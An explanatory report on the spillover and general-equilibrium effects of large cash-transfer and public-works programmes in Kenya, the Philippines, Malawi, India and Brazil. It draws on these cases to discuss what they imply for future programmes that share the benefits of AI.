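# Second-order effects of large aid programmes and what they imply for AI benefit programmes

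## What are second-order effects, and why can a small trial miss them?

A second-order effect of an aid programme is any effect beyond the programme's direct effect on the people who receive the benefit. Suppose a charity pays cash to poor families in a farming district. The direct effect is the extra food, roofing or schooling that those families buy. When the families spend the money, a shopkeeper who received nothing sells more, a labourer finds more days of work, and a neighbour may pay more for maize. Food aid, small loans and vaccines also affect people who never received them, through crop prices, politics, the spread of disease and trust in health workers.

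Development economists have measured second-order effects for some large programmes and still argue about others. Their findings are now useful for AI benefit programmes too, because companies, charities and governments plan to share the gains from AI with very large numbers of people. Cash transfers already cover up to 1.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Cash Transfers* (Niehaus and Suri, 2025). At that scale, a side effect worth a dollar or two per neighbour adds up to a great deal of money.

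### The basic terms

A spillover is an effect on people or firms that did not receive the benefit, such as the shopkeeper's extra sales. Every spillover is a second-order effect, but some second-order effects fall on recipients. For example, a family that receives cash also pays the higher price of maize.

A market is in equilibrium when prices have settled and neither buyers nor sellers have a reason to change what they do. A partial-equilibrium estimate is an effect measured while prices, wages and everyone else's behaviour stay the same. If one family gets the money for a goat, it pays the going price and nobody else is affected. If every family in the district buys a goat in the same month, the price of goats jumps, breeders elsewhere send animals to the market, and more people are needed to herd them. These are general-equilibrium effects, which arise because prices, wages or production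 adjust when many people change their behaviour at once.

Recipients' spending is income for someone else, so the total gain in a district can exceed the sum that the charity paid in. The transfer multiplier is the rise in local income or output per dollar transferred. The Berkeley economist Miguel (2025), in *Spillovers and General Equilibrium Effects*, defines it as

M = (ΔGDP₀ + ΔGDP₁ + … + ΔGDPₙ) / T

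where T is the total transferred into the local economy and each ΔGDP is the change in local output in one period, over a span of roughly two years. The simplest model of how M can exceed one works in rounds. Suppose people spend 75 cents of every extra dollar on local goods, which lies within the range of 70 to 76 cents that Miguel gives for rural Kenya. A one-dollar transfer then brings local sellers 75 cents. They spend three quarters of that locally, which adds 56 cents, and the next round adds 42. The rounds sum to 0.75 / (1 − 0.75), or three dollars. If people spent only half of each extra dollar locally, the sum would be one dollar.

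That arithmetic holds only where there is slack, meaning capacity that is idle for lack of customers. Where farmers and shopkeepers already sell all they can produce, extra demand raises prices and leaves the neighbours worse off. The result also depends on openness, which is how much a local economy trades with other places. A dollar that a recipient spends in the next city does not benefit sellers at home.

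Second-order effects go beyond prices and multipliers. Miguel sorts the broader effects of social protection programmes into three classes. Some occur within the household, such as changes in violence between partners or in how recipients' children fare years later. Others work through markets and reach local households and businesses that received nothing from the programme. The third class is social and political, and includes effects on governance, norms, tax revenue and the risk of armed conflict. Market effects are the easiest to add up because they are measured in money. Miguel notes that things without a market price, such as public goods or people's dislike of inequality, are harder to value.

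Niehaus and Suri distinguish effects that only redistribute gains from effects that change the total. For example, when a programme pushes up wages, workers gain at employers' expense, which economists call a pecuniary externality. When more schooling leads to inventions and new jobs, the total grows.

### A village of 100 households

Researchers often measure an aid programme with a randomized trial. They randomly choose who receives the benefit and compare the recipients with a control group that does not. Because the groups differ only by chance, a later difference between them should be the effect of the benefit. This holds only if the benefit does not affect the control group. Statisticians call that condition the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, and any spillover onto the control group violates it.

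Suppose a lottery gives a benefit to 50 of the 100 households in a village. Each recipient household ends up 10 better off, but their spending pushes up local prices and leaves each of the other 50 households 4 worse off. Researchers who subtract the second group's change from the first's report a gain of 10 − (−4) = 14. The village as a whole has gained 50 × 10 − 50 × 4 = 300, or 3 per household. The reported figure is more than four times the true average, partly because it counts the neighbours' loss as part of the gain.

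If the neighbours instead gain 4 each because recipients buy from them, the researchers report an effect of 10 − 4 = 6, while the true average gain is 7. The programme helped everybody, but its reported effect is less than half the 14 reported for the programme that hurt half the village.

Neither the trial figure nor the village average predicts what would happen if all 100 households got the benefit. There would be no non-recipients, and 100 households would be spending the benefit instead of 50. If the price rise harms recipients as much as their neighbours, and doubles when the number of recipients doubles, then the recipients' gain of 10 consists of a gain of 14 at the old prices minus a loss of 4 from the price rise. At full coverage the loss is 8, so each household gains 6. In the reversed village, under the same assumptions, recipients gain 6 directly, the spillover doubles to 8,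 and each household gains 14.

| | Neighbours lose 4 | Neighbours gain 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change for each recipient household | +10 | +10 |
| Change for each non-recipient household | −4 | +4 |
| Gain that the trial yields | 14 | 6 |
| True village average, half covered | 3 | 7 |
| Gain per household, all covered (on the assumptions above) | 6 | 14 |

Choosing between these two programmes on the trial results would mean choosing the worse one, whether the plan was to cover half the village or all of it. The 14 in the first village is a sound partial-equilibrium estimate of what one household would gain if it alone received the benefit and prices stayed the same.

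The assumption that the price loss doubles may be wrong. Once maize is expensive enough, traders may truck it in from the next town, and the loss would level off. Or the village may have a single mill that copes with 50 customers but has long queues at 100. To find out, researchers need to compare places with different levels of saturation, the share of people or villages in an area that receive the benefit. Some trials now vary that share at random. The village average of 3 also holds only if the maize sellers live outside the village, because the 4 that a neighbour loses to higher prices is income for the sellers.

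Miguel has a general way of writing all this down. Let v(Tᵢ, T) be the welfare of household i when it receives Tᵢ and other eligible households in the area receive T. The benefit is worth Tᵢ* to that household, where

v(Tᵢ*, 0) = v(Tᵢ, T)

Tᵢ* is the payment that would leave the household equally well off if nobody else had received anything. Without general-equilibrium effects, T makes no difference and a dollar received is worth a dollar. In the first village, a non-recipient has Tᵢ = 0 and Tᵢ* = −4, and a recipient's benefit of 14 is worth only 10. Miguel cautions that household spending, the usual measure of welfare in this field, can rise because prices rose or because people worked longer hours or ran down their assets. The increase does not measure a true gain in any of these cases.

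Small trials also have trouble detecting losses spread thinly over many neighbours. Suppose the charity gives the benefit to only 5 of the 100 households. On the same assumptions, higher prices cost each household 0.4, and an ordinary survey is unlikely to distinguish so small a loss from the normal variation in family budgets. In total, the 95 neighbours lose 38 and the 5 recipients gain 68. The neighbours' losses offset more than half of the recipients' gain, but the researchers still report a gain of 14 per recipient. Niehaus and Suri point out that in real programmes, too, the spillover on each neighbour may be small but matter enormously in total, because there are so many neighbours.

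If the control group were in a distant village, the researchers would report 10, which is correct for the recipients. But they would miss the neighbours' loss unless they surveyed the neighbours too. Niehaus and Suri write that economists have learned about such effects from a handful of large experiments and natural experiments, in which whole villages or districts got the benefit while others did not. In one of these, a cash trial in rural Kenya, researchers also surveyed neighbours, businesses and market prices.

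### What an AI benefit programme can be

An AI benefit programme is an organised effort to give many people cash from AI profits, services delivered by AI, or goods found or targeted with AI. The distributor is the company, government or charity that decides who gets the benefit, when and on what terms. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that countries can share with each other, which are the resources used to build AI, such as computing power and data, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

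Programmes that reach individual people take several forms. One is cash from AI profits. The closest thing to an example is Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), in which the maker of the Claude models commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make "direct distributions to specific populations". Another form is AI advice. The charity GiveDirectly has tested an unrestricted chatbot alongside its cash payments in rural Rwanda, and according to its *The robots work at night* (2026), recipients use chatbots to plan businesses and to ask questions they cannot take to anyone else. A third is aid targeted by AI. In 2020, Togo's government used machine learning on phone records and satellite images to pick out poor people for its Novissi emergency payments, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026 Concept Note* lists the allocation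 of government resources among the established uses of such predictions. A fourth is medicines found with AI, such as rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs that Insilico Medicine has tested in patients in China. Such a drug becomes a benefit programme only when someone pays to get it to large numbers of patients.

New AI philanthropy could be large. ICTworks, a website that covers technology in international development, calculated that three pools of this money would provide about $17 billion a year if they paid out 5% annually, as American private foundations must. That compares with the $9 billion annual payout that the Gates Foundation's board endorsed in January 2026. Actual AI giving is much smaller so far. The OpenAI Foundation, one of the donors, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

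### Old aid programmes as evidence

AI benefit programmes are too new to have a record of second-order effects comparable to that of older aid programmes. The older programmes are the natural place to look because they are the best-measured cases of outsiders quickly giving something valuable to millions of people. Niehaus and Suri cite a database with 315 studies of cash transfers alone, but the studies are unevenly spread across countries. Kenya's share of the studies is ten times its share of the population of low- and middle-income countries, while India has 21% of that population and 1.6% of the studies.

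AI benefit programmes most resemble aid programmes when they give cash. Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*, reports that GiveDirectly is paying as many as 230,000 adults in two districts of Malawi roughly $700 each, about a year of the country's output per person. Diarra (2026), in *Malawi Cash Transfers*, reports that the founders of the design-software company Canva have given $150 million towards cash transfers there. A Malawian shopkeeper has no reason to treat customers differently if their money came from an AI fortune instead. The analogy is looser for advice. A farmer who asks a chatbot about a crop disease does not use up anything her neighbour needed, so the effects to look for are on the people who used to give such advice, and on the price of the crop if many farmers harvest more of it.

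One limit of the analogy is the speed of rollout. The Kenyan households received their cash in three payments over eight months, which gave shopkeepers time to restock. When aid spreads gradually, researchers can also compare villages still waiting with those already covered. A company can switch on a software service for a whole country in a day, which leaves no comparison group. Donors can change their plans quickly too. In November 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk had pledged $18 billion in SpaceX shares for American children, double what he had offered the month before. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but only if governments close gaps in power,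 connectivity, skills and institutions. A village without a signal will not get an AI service quickly, however fast the company releases it.

The other limit is dependence on one supplier. Cash belongs to the family once the charity has paid it, and any shop will take it. An AI service stays under the control of the company that runs it, which can change it, raise its price or withdraw it for every user at once. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cautions developing countries against "deepening dependence on any single supplier". Dennis and colleagues add that a powerful state or company could use the sharing of AI to press weaker governments into policies against their own interests. Donors could always threaten to stop sending food, but a government can get grain elsewhere, while a health ministry that has built its clinics around one company's model would have to retrain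 staff and rebuild its systems. A pilot in a few dozen clinics is unlikely to reveal these problems, because the supplier has good reason to keep the service cheap and running while the pilot lasts.

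## What happens to neighbours and prices when a village gets cash?

The most detailed measurements come from Siaya County, a poor and densely settled farming area in western Kenya. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households there. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) tracked the money through local shops, farms and markets. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, they found that neighbours who received nothing increased their spending about as much as recipients did, while prices barely moved. In the Philippines, by contrast, a cash programme raised egg prices, and more of the neighbours' children grew up too short for their age.

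### How the Kenyan trial worked

The trial covered 653 villages of about 100 households each. GiveDirectly counted households with thatched roofs as poor, and about a third qualified. In 328 randomly chosen villages, every qualifying household received three mobile phone payments, together worth three quarters of such a household's yearly spending. Nobody in the other 325 villages received anything.

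The researchers sorted the villages into 68 groups by administrative area, and a second lottery set the share of villages in each group that got the cash. The share was two thirds in 33 groups and one third in the other 35. This is called a randomized saturation design, because both who is treated and what share of each area is treated are assigned by lottery. Over the twelve months when payments were highest, they equalled about 16% of a year's output in the treated villages.

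The two lotteries varied how much cash each household was exposed to. The researchers added up the money paid into a household's own village, then the money paid into other villages within 2 km, then between 2 and 4 km, and so on. They estimated how spending, income and sales changed with each amount, and used a statistical criterion to decide how many of these rings to keep. For almost every outcome, they kept only the innermost ring. To get the programme's total effect, they multiplied the estimated effects by the average exposure. This method misses any effect that reached the whole study area equally, because no unaffected village is left for comparison. Since the spillovers mostly ran in the same direction as the direct effects, Egger and colleagues expect this omission to make their totals too low.

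At the end, the researchers surveyed 8,239 households and more than 3,000 shops, workshops and other businesses. They surveyed the median household about 11 months after its last large payment. They also recorded the prices of 70 goods, from maize to nails, at 61 markets every month for over two years.

### Families, shops and prices

The money amounts below are annual and in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. On that scale the transfer was worth $1,871.

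Recipient households spent $339 more than they would have without the programme, a rise of 13%. Their holdings of livestock, furniture and similar assets rose by 26%, and the value of their homes by 79%. They did not work fewer hours or spend noticeably more on alcohol, tobacco or gambling.

Households that received nothing also spent 13% more, or $335. The two groups look alike partly because recipients had already spent most of the cash by the time of the survey, much of it probably in the first few months. The researchers found no sign that the neighbours paid for their extra spending by borrowing, selling animals or accepting gifts. Gifts from other households, for instance, rose by about $9. The neighbours' income rose by $225, of which $183 was wages. Their hours of work did not rise significantly, so the likely reason is higher hourly pay, although that estimate is only marginally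 significant.

The wages came from local businesses, which had more customers. Business revenue rose by 65% in the treated villages and by 48% in the villages that got no cash, because recipients shopped across village boundaries. An ordinary trial, which only compares treated villages with control villages, would have missed this. When the researchers made that comparison, business revenue was $30 per household lower in the treated villages, a gap that could easily be chance.

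Consumer prices rose by 0.1% on average. In the month when the most cash arrived near a market, the estimated rise was 0.4%, and the researchers can rule out anything much above 1%. No single product's price rose by more than 1.2%. In the most isolated markets, prices of goods that are hard to transport rose slightly more than average, by 0.2 to 0.3%.

### Deriving the multiplier

Egger and colleagues calculated the transfer multiplier in two ways, using separate data. Adding up extra household consumption, durable goods and business investment gave 2.58, and adding up extra profits, wages, rents and taxes gave 2.47. The result is therefore usually summarised as each dollar adding about $2.50 to local output within roughly two and a half years.

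The rounds of spending described earlier give a rough check. The transfer is a gift and does not itself count as output. If m is the share of each extra dollar that people spend on locally produced goods, the first round adds m to output, the second adds m², and so on:

M = m + m² + m³ + …

Multiply both sides by m and the result is the same series without its first term, so M − mM = m, and therefore

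M = m / (1 − m)

To estimate m, the researchers worked out that recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar over 27 months. At most 18 to 20 cents of every dollar spent locally went to goods brought in from outside. That leaves 0.93 × 0.82, or about 0.76, the top of the 0.70 to 0.76 range from Miguel, who is one of the trial's authors. The formula is sensitive to m:

| Share spent on local goods, m | Multiplier, m / (1 − m) |
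|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 |

The measured multiplier of 2.5 lies within the range that the formula gives for Kenya, which is reassuring, but the check is loose. It assumes that neighbours spend their extra income as recipients do, and that sellers can always produce more at the old price. The estimate of m also relies on data from an earlier GiveDirectly trial nearby, because Egger and colleagues surveyed few households in the first months after payment.

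That same gap makes the multiplier imprecise. Its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance, is 1.39, so values from about 1.1 to 3.9 lie within one standard error of the estimate. Leaving out the first nine months lowers the two figures to 2.07 and 1.44. A test that uses both measures together rejects a multiplier below one with about 93% confidence. The trial is therefore good evidence that output rose, but weaker evidence for any particular multiplier. A distributor that budgeted on $2.50 of growth per dollar would be relying on the trial's least certain result.

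### Why prices stayed low: the idle mill

A demand shock of 16% of local output would normally raise prices. Egger and colleagues think spare capacity in Siaya's small businesses kept prices from rising.

A typical village there has one grain mill. The miller has already bought the machine and has to be at the mill all day, whether two people bring maize or twenty. If he can serve eight customers an hour and only two come, he can serve six more at the old price, because the extra grinding costs him little except fuel. If he charged more, some customers would walk to the next village, since the average household has seven other villages within 2 km. Shopkeepers and welders also have idle time, because each business needs at least one person even when few customers come.

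The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers did not measure idle capacity. But they found that the average non-farm business saw only 1.9 customers an hour and that 69% had a single worker. Output grew mainly in shops and small manufacturing, where much of the work is done to order, without a matching rise in hours worked, land or machinery. The extra hours of paid work could explain at most about a 5% rise in output, far less than the rise they measured, so the neighbours' gain did not come mainly from giving up rest.

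GiveDirectly's *Study* (2025) estimates that the average business was producing about 60% of its potential output before the cash came. The researchers' formal model of this slack correctly predicted the low inflation but predicted less growth than they had measured. Either something besides slack contributed to the growth, or the true multiplier is lower than 2.5, which the wide margin of error allows.

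### Fewer infant deaths

In 2023 a team that included three of the original authors carried out a census of births in the study villages and recorded more than 100,000, going back to 2011. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cash cut deaths before the age of one by 48% among babies born to recipient households while payments were going out. In the control villages 40 of every 1,000 comparable babies died, so this is about 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. Deaths before the age of five fell by an estimated 45%. A simpler comparison, which uses the two lotteries directly and ignores distances between villages, gives reductions of 44% before the age of one and 31% before five.

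About 40 fewer babies per 1,000 died when their families were receiving payments in the month of the birth. There was essentially no reduction when the last payment came before the final three months of pregnancy, presumably because families had spent the money by then. The effect also disappeared after the programme ended. The cash apparently worked by paying for what a family needs around a birth. Hospital births rose by 45%, and women in late pregnancy or with a newborn worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of about half. Deaths from birth complications and other newborn conditions fell by 75%.

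A change in who had children seems unlikely to explain the fall in infant deaths. Births rose by about 10% for a time, but deaths fell most among babies whose mothers were already pregnant when the family learned it would be paid. Infant deaths had also been similar in both sets of villages from 2011 to 2014. The estimates rely on parents' recall of births and deaths, which national health surveys also use.

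Part of the reduction in infant deaths was a second-order effect, since babies in recipient households were more likely to survive when nearby villages had also received cash. Among neighbours who received nothing, Walker and colleagues found no overall change in infant deaths, though there were some signs of a fall among the poorest. The neighbours were richer to begin with and had fewer infant deaths, so an improvement would be harder to detect.

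Survival improved most in households whose later spending rose least. A family that let a pregnant woman rest gave up some income, which would look like a weaker result in a consumption survey. The original endline surveys showed no overall change in recipients' self-reported health. Researchers found the improvement in survival, the programme's largest known benefit, only because they took a census of births six years after the last payments.

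### Eggs in the Philippines

The Philippine government's programme paid poor families monthly for several years if they met certain conditions. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023) compared villages in a randomized evaluation, *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, and found that the programme raised the prices of perishable foods in some markets. Among young children in households that did not qualify, stunting (being too short for one's age) rose by 11 percentage points, or 34%, which implies that the rate went from about 32% to about 43%. The harm was greater in villages that were more remote or received more cash, and it was still there two and a half years after the programme began.

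*When Does Cash Affect Prices?*, a Center for Global Development post by one of the study's researchers, explains the mechanism. In the villages with the highest saturation, egg prices rose by up to 25%, while rice and sugar prices did not change. Traders can store rice and truck it in, but eggs break and spoil, and a remote village cannot restock them quickly. Families just above the programme's poverty line of about $2.15 a day per person, who were not rich themselves, paid more for eggs and bought fewer, and their children grew less.

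The evidence that the programme raised egg prices is good, because in national data on 93 foods, perishable foods also became more expensive as the programme expanded, while the others did not. The link from egg prices to children's height is an inference, and an 11-point rise in stunting is large for a price change of that size. Still, the harm was greatest in remote villages with many recipients, as the price explanation predicts, and the trial design makes a chance difference between the villages unlikely.

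Saturation was much higher in the Philippines than in Kenya. In the median village 65% of households qualified, and in some villages as many as 95%. In *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children*, an earlier version of the study, Filmer, Friedman and colleagues estimated that the transfers added 15% to village income at median saturation, close to the 16% in Kenya's treated villages. In Kenya, however, the extra demand came from a single round of payments and was spread over a wider area because there were untreated villages in between, while Philippine shoppers had more money every month for years.

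### A year's income at once in Khongoni

Starting in 2023, GiveDirectly gave about $550 to every adult in Khongoni, a sub-district of Malawi, reaching more than 85,000 people. The total was roughly equal to a year of the area's economic output, making it several times larger, relative to the local economy, than the payments in Kenya. If the amount of cash were the main danger, prices in Khongoni should have jumped.

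Researchers found that prices rose by about 1% more in Khongoni's markets than in the surrounding area, and that the difference had disappeared after five months, according to GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025). The charity says the rise was small and brief because recipients spent the money over several months and could shop in the nearby city of Lilongwe, and because traders ordered more stock. Some traders also said they had kept prices steady so that they would still have a good reputation once the cash ran out.

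In GiveDirectly's own surveys, the share of adults living above the World Bank's line of $3 a day rose from 36% to 79% within a year, and incomes rose two and a half times. The charity compared the same population before and after the payments, without a control group, so a good harvest or a change in how people answered would count as an effect of the cash. GiveDirectly first put the baseline at 18%, and now thinks it was between 18% and 36%. The 79% includes an estimated value for the use of goods such as solar panels and new roofs, and without that it is 65%. Many people probably did become much better off, since each adult received a large sum. A randomized trial now under way in another Malawian district, Chiradzulu, will give a clearer estimate of the gain.

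Every adult in Khongoni was paid, so the results can't settle how cash affects neighbours in the same village who receive none. They do show that a huge inflow of cash need not push up prices where goods can come in easily from a city.

### Wages in rural India

Public works can have similar effects through wages. India's rural employment guarantee, NREGA, offers poor people paid work on public projects. Miguel describes a study by Muralidharan and colleagues (2023) in which the government introduced biometric smart cards for paying these workers in some of 157 sub-districts, chosen at random. The cards made the programme reach more people and pay them more reliably.

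Participants earned more, but 86% of their gain came from outside the programme. Private employers paid higher wages and hired workers for more days, and the number of local businesses grew. Consumer prices did not rise meaningfully. Large landowners lost income because they paid more for labour and earned less per acre.

Miguel offers two explanations, which may both be true, for why employers hired more people at a higher wage. One is a multiplier like Kenya's, with poor workers spending their new earnings locally. The other is that a few landowners had enough power over the local labour market to hold wages down. Suppose a landowner employs ten workers at 100 rupees a day, and an eleventh would come only for 110. If he has to pay everyone the same, the eleventh costs him 110 plus a rise of 10 for each of the other ten, or 210, so he does not hire. If the public programme offers everybody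 110, he must pay that to keep his ten workers anyway, and the eleventh now costs only 110. He earns less than before, but he may hire one more. Consistent with this explanation, employment grew most where a few people owned much of the land.

### Who gains among those left out

The average neighbour in Siaya gained, but better-off neighbours gained far more than poor ones. Non-recipients were either households with metal roofs, which were too well off to qualify, or households with thatched roofs in villages that lost the lottery. Wiebe (2024), in *Reanalysis of Egger et al. (2022)*, points to a breakdown in the original paper's appendix, in which the better-off households spent $411 more a year and the poor ones only $21 more. Wiebe also reran the study's code and found no errors that threaten its main results. This check matters because Paul Niehaus, one of the study's five authors, is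 a co-founder of GiveDirectly and was chairman of its board.

Wealth alone does not explain the difference. Among households with metal roofs, those with few assets gained at least as much as those with many. Households without a business beforehand gained more than those with one. Egger and colleagues suggest that employers' extra demand for labour raised the wages of better-off people because poorer people may not compete for the same jobs, but nobody has a full explanation. The people who most resembled the recipients mostly missed out on the gains in Siaya. GiveDirectly acknowledges in *How do cash transfers impact the people who don't receive them?* (2019) that the gap between the poorest and the least poor within villages widened slightly.

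The Kenyan spillovers look unusual compared with those in other experiments. *Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs* (Baseler, Gazeaud and Snowberg, 2026) used a set of experiments with cash and goods to study households that received nothing, and found that on average their consumption and the value of their assets hardly changed. Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. In Siaya, businesses in untreated villages gained almost as much as those in treated ones, so any experiment that used such villages as its control group would find little spillover even if there was a lot. Most programmes may also be too small to set off the chain of spending seen in Kenya.

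Baseler and colleagues also found that when a lottery within a village decided who got the benefit, the losing households were psychologically worse off. The harm appeared only in the longer term and was concentrated among the poorest of them. It did not appear where a rule such as a poverty test decided. A family excluded because its roof is metal rather than thatched may find the rule harsh, but it can see the reason for it, while a family that loses a lottery sees an equally poor neighbour benefit by chance. The Kenyan trial fits this pattern. It used a rule within villages and lotteries only between them, and Egger and colleagues found no worsening in neighbours' psychological well-being at the time of their survey.

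Such harm also inflates the measured benefit when a trial compares winners with losers, as the price loss did in the invented village of 100 households.

### What separates good outcomes from bad ones

| | Cash compared with the local economy | Prices | People who received nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siaya, Kenya: one-off, a third of households in treated villages | About 16% of a year's output | Up 0.1% | Better-off neighbours gained, and poor households in control villages did not |
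| Philippines: monthly for years, 65% of households in the median village | About 15% of village income | Eggs up to 25% dearer, rice and sugar unchanged | More stunting among children |
| Khongoni, Malawi: one-off, every adult | About 100% of a year's output | Up about 1%, for under five months | Almost nobody inside the area |
| India: better payment of public-works wages | Not comparable | No meaningful rise | Private wages rose, and large landowners lost |

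The largest cash inflow had almost no effect on prices, so the size of the inflow does not explain why these cases differ. According to the Center for Global Development post by a co-author of the Philippine study, prices rise only when demand increases a lot and supply cannot keep up. Supply can keep up when local sellers use idle capacity, as Siaya's millers did, or when traders bring in goods from elsewhere, as they did in Khongoni. Neither was possible for eggs in a remote Philippine village, because hens could not lay more to meet demand and the road was too long to bring in fresh eggs. Even after two and a half years of steady demand, supply had not grown enough to undo the harm.

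The same post mentions newer work on the Kenyan data, which suggests that busy urban markets may be prone to inflation because their shops have less idle time, so the risk may not be limited to remote places. It depends on the good and how it reaches buyers. A village may have an idle mill but no way to get more eggs, and a town that can truck in eggs may have no spare barbers. A trial in Mexico that compared cash with food, however, found price changes mainly in remote villages and only small ones elsewhere.

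Good roads also have a drawback for the neighbours, because the openness to trade that keeps prices steady lowers m. Some of Khongoni's cash probably ended up with traders in Lilongwe, who benefited indirectly but would not appear in any village survey.

How a programme affects people outside it depends largely on whether they sell what recipients want or buy it. In Siaya, the metal-roofed families outside the programme sold goods and labour, and recipients wanted more of both. In the Philippines, families just over the poverty line competed with recipients for the same eggs. Indian landowners were buying labour that had become more expensive. A distributor can check in advance whether any group it plans to leave out sells or buys what recipients will want. Those most at risk are people slightly too well off to qualify who spend most of their income on food, and a strict poverty line leaves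 out many of them in places where most of their neighbours qualify.

Paying everybody in a village leaves no neighbours out and avoids the resentment that a lottery causes. It also raises the share of people who receive cash, which pushed up egg prices in the Philippines. The post recommends paying whole places in such cases, phasing in the payments, adding specific foods in remote areas, and tracking the prices of perishable foods. Tracking these prices is cheap, and an average price index cannot replace it, because a 25% rise in egg prices would hardly move an index that is mostly rice, sugar and soap. None of these local studies could test the effects of paying a whole country, such as any change in the exchange rate.

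## Would the same hold for payments to a whole country?

The same would hold only in part. A shopkeeper with idle time would still sell more if everybody in the country received cash. But a national payment can also change the exchange rate, interest rates and taxes. Nobody could have measured those effects in Khongoni, where GiveDirectly paid about 85,000 people $550 each. The total, about $47 million, was roughly 0.4% of Malawi's GDP.

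A bigger village trial would not solve the problem, because comparing villages misses anything that affects all of them equally. Suppose a cash programme led Kenya's central bank to raise interest rates. A miller in a village without cash would pay the same higher rate on his loan as a miller in a village with it. Both would be worse off, but comparing them would not reveal it. The comparison would also miss the effect of a national tax to fund the programme. In Siaya, the money came from donors abroad, so Kenyans were not taxed to fund it.

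It is also unclear whether national supply could meet the extra demand if a whole country were paid. Prices in Khongoni stayed steady partly because recipients could shop in Lilongwe. If everybody in Lilongwe had received $550 in the same months, the city's shops would have had queues too, and much of the extra stock would have had to come from abroad.

### How a gift of dollars can hurt exporters

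A charity that wants to pay Malawians has dollars and needs kwacha, the local currency, so it sells its dollars to a bank. A small sale hardly affects the price of a dollar, but a very large one supplies more dollars than importers want to buy at the old price. The price of a dollar then falls, say from 2,000 kwacha to 1,600, which means the kwacha has appreciated.

Imported phones and fertiliser now cost less, but a farmer who grows tobacco for export loses. Suppose she sells a kilo for $2 and spends 3,000 kwacha growing it. At the old rate she receives 4,000 kwacha and keeps 1,000. At the new rate she receives 3,200 and keeps 200. A one-fifth fall in the dollar's value in kwacha has cut her profit by four fifths. She may also have to pay her workers more, because recipients' spending has created other jobs for them. Economists call this harm to exporters Dutch disease, after the difficulties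 of Dutch manufacturers when the Netherlands began exporting natural gas.

A fixed exchange rate does not necessarily protect her. The central bank can hold the dollar at 2,000 kwacha by buying the charity's dollars with newly issued money. If the extra kwacha push up wages and prices at home, her costs rise while her income stays the same. Economists therefore look at the real exchange rate, which compares prices at home and abroad in one currency and can rise even when the official rate stays fixed.

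Capital controls, which are limits on moving savings across the border, also affect the outcome. Every dollar of a foreign gift has to end up somewhere:

gift = extra imports + exports forgone + extra savings held abroad

Where money can move freely, banks and richer households can keep some of the dollars abroad and bring them home later, but a closed capital account prevents this. Unless the central bank holds the dollars as reserves, the country has to import more or export less straight away, and its currency has to rise enough to make that happen.

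### A model of Malawi

In *Cash Transfers in Developing Countries*, Mendes, Miyamoto and colleagues (2026) model Malawi's economy to study what happens as a cash programme grows. They say the country has a closed capital account. The model divides Malawi into a region that receives cash and one that does not, both trading with the rest of the world. Prices in the model adjust slowly, so extra spending can raise output before it raises prices. The economists set the model's main quantities using survey data from the trial in Chiradzulu.

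When the programme is small, each dollar raises output in the region that receives it by about one dollar. That is well below the $2.50 that researchers measured in Kenya, though the Kenyan margin of error is so wide that the two figures barely conflict. The size of the effect depends on how slowly prices adjust, how many households spend all the money they have, and how much of their spending goes to local goods.

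The effect on the other region depends on policy. With a closed capital account it can lose output, because the real exchange rate rises and exports fall. With freer movement of capital it can gain, and gain even more if the exchange rate is fixed. A central bank with a floating currency can raise interest rates to cool the extra spending, but one that has to defend a fixed exchange rate while money crosses the border freely cannot, because higher interest rates would draw in more foreign money.

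When Mendes and colleagues scaled the programme up in their model, the multiplier shrank both in the region receiving cash and in Malawi as a whole, mostly because of the closed capital account. No payment on that scale exists to test these predictions against. The direction of the change is easier to trust than its size, because the accounting above holds for any country.

Malawi's currency market is also more complicated than any model of it. *Does Malawi's exchange rate regime keep prices low* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes several parallel exchange rates alongside the official one. It finds that ordinary people benefit little from the official rate because so many goods are imported at the informal rates. A joint paper by IFPRI and Malawi's planning commission, quoted by the Center for Global Development, attributes restricted access to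 foreign currency to the overvalued official rate. Because dollars are so scarce there, a large gift could do a lot of good by paying for fuel and medicine.

The exchange rate the distributor gets matters, though. Suppose a dollar costs twice as much on the street as at the official rate. A charity that has to sell its dollars at the official rate delivers half as many kwacha as it could have, and the rest of the value goes to whoever gets to buy those dollars cheaply.

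### Brazil's national programme

The best evidence on a nationwide government programme comes from Brazil. Bolsa Família pays poor families every month, and by 2012 it reached about a quarter of the population at a cost of around 0.6% of GDP. In 2009 the government added almost two million families and changed the formula for sharing out places among municipalities. *Cash Transfers and the Local Economy* (Gerard, Naritomi and Silva, 2025) compares municipalities that gained many places with those where the number of recipients barely changed.

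Formal private jobs, meaning those registered with the state, rose by 2 to 3% where the programme grew. About two thirds of the increase came from workers who received no Bolsa Família payments in the years studied. The increase was concentrated in businesses that sell locally, such as shops and services. Wages for comparable workers did not change, and neither did local prices of motor fuel and cooking gas, the only prices the economists could track.

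Gerard and colleagues infer a multiplier between 1.46 and 1.95 from the rise in jobs. Municipal GDP figures give a multiplier of about 5, but they suspect this is too high, because statisticians have to estimate much of a municipality's output indirectly.

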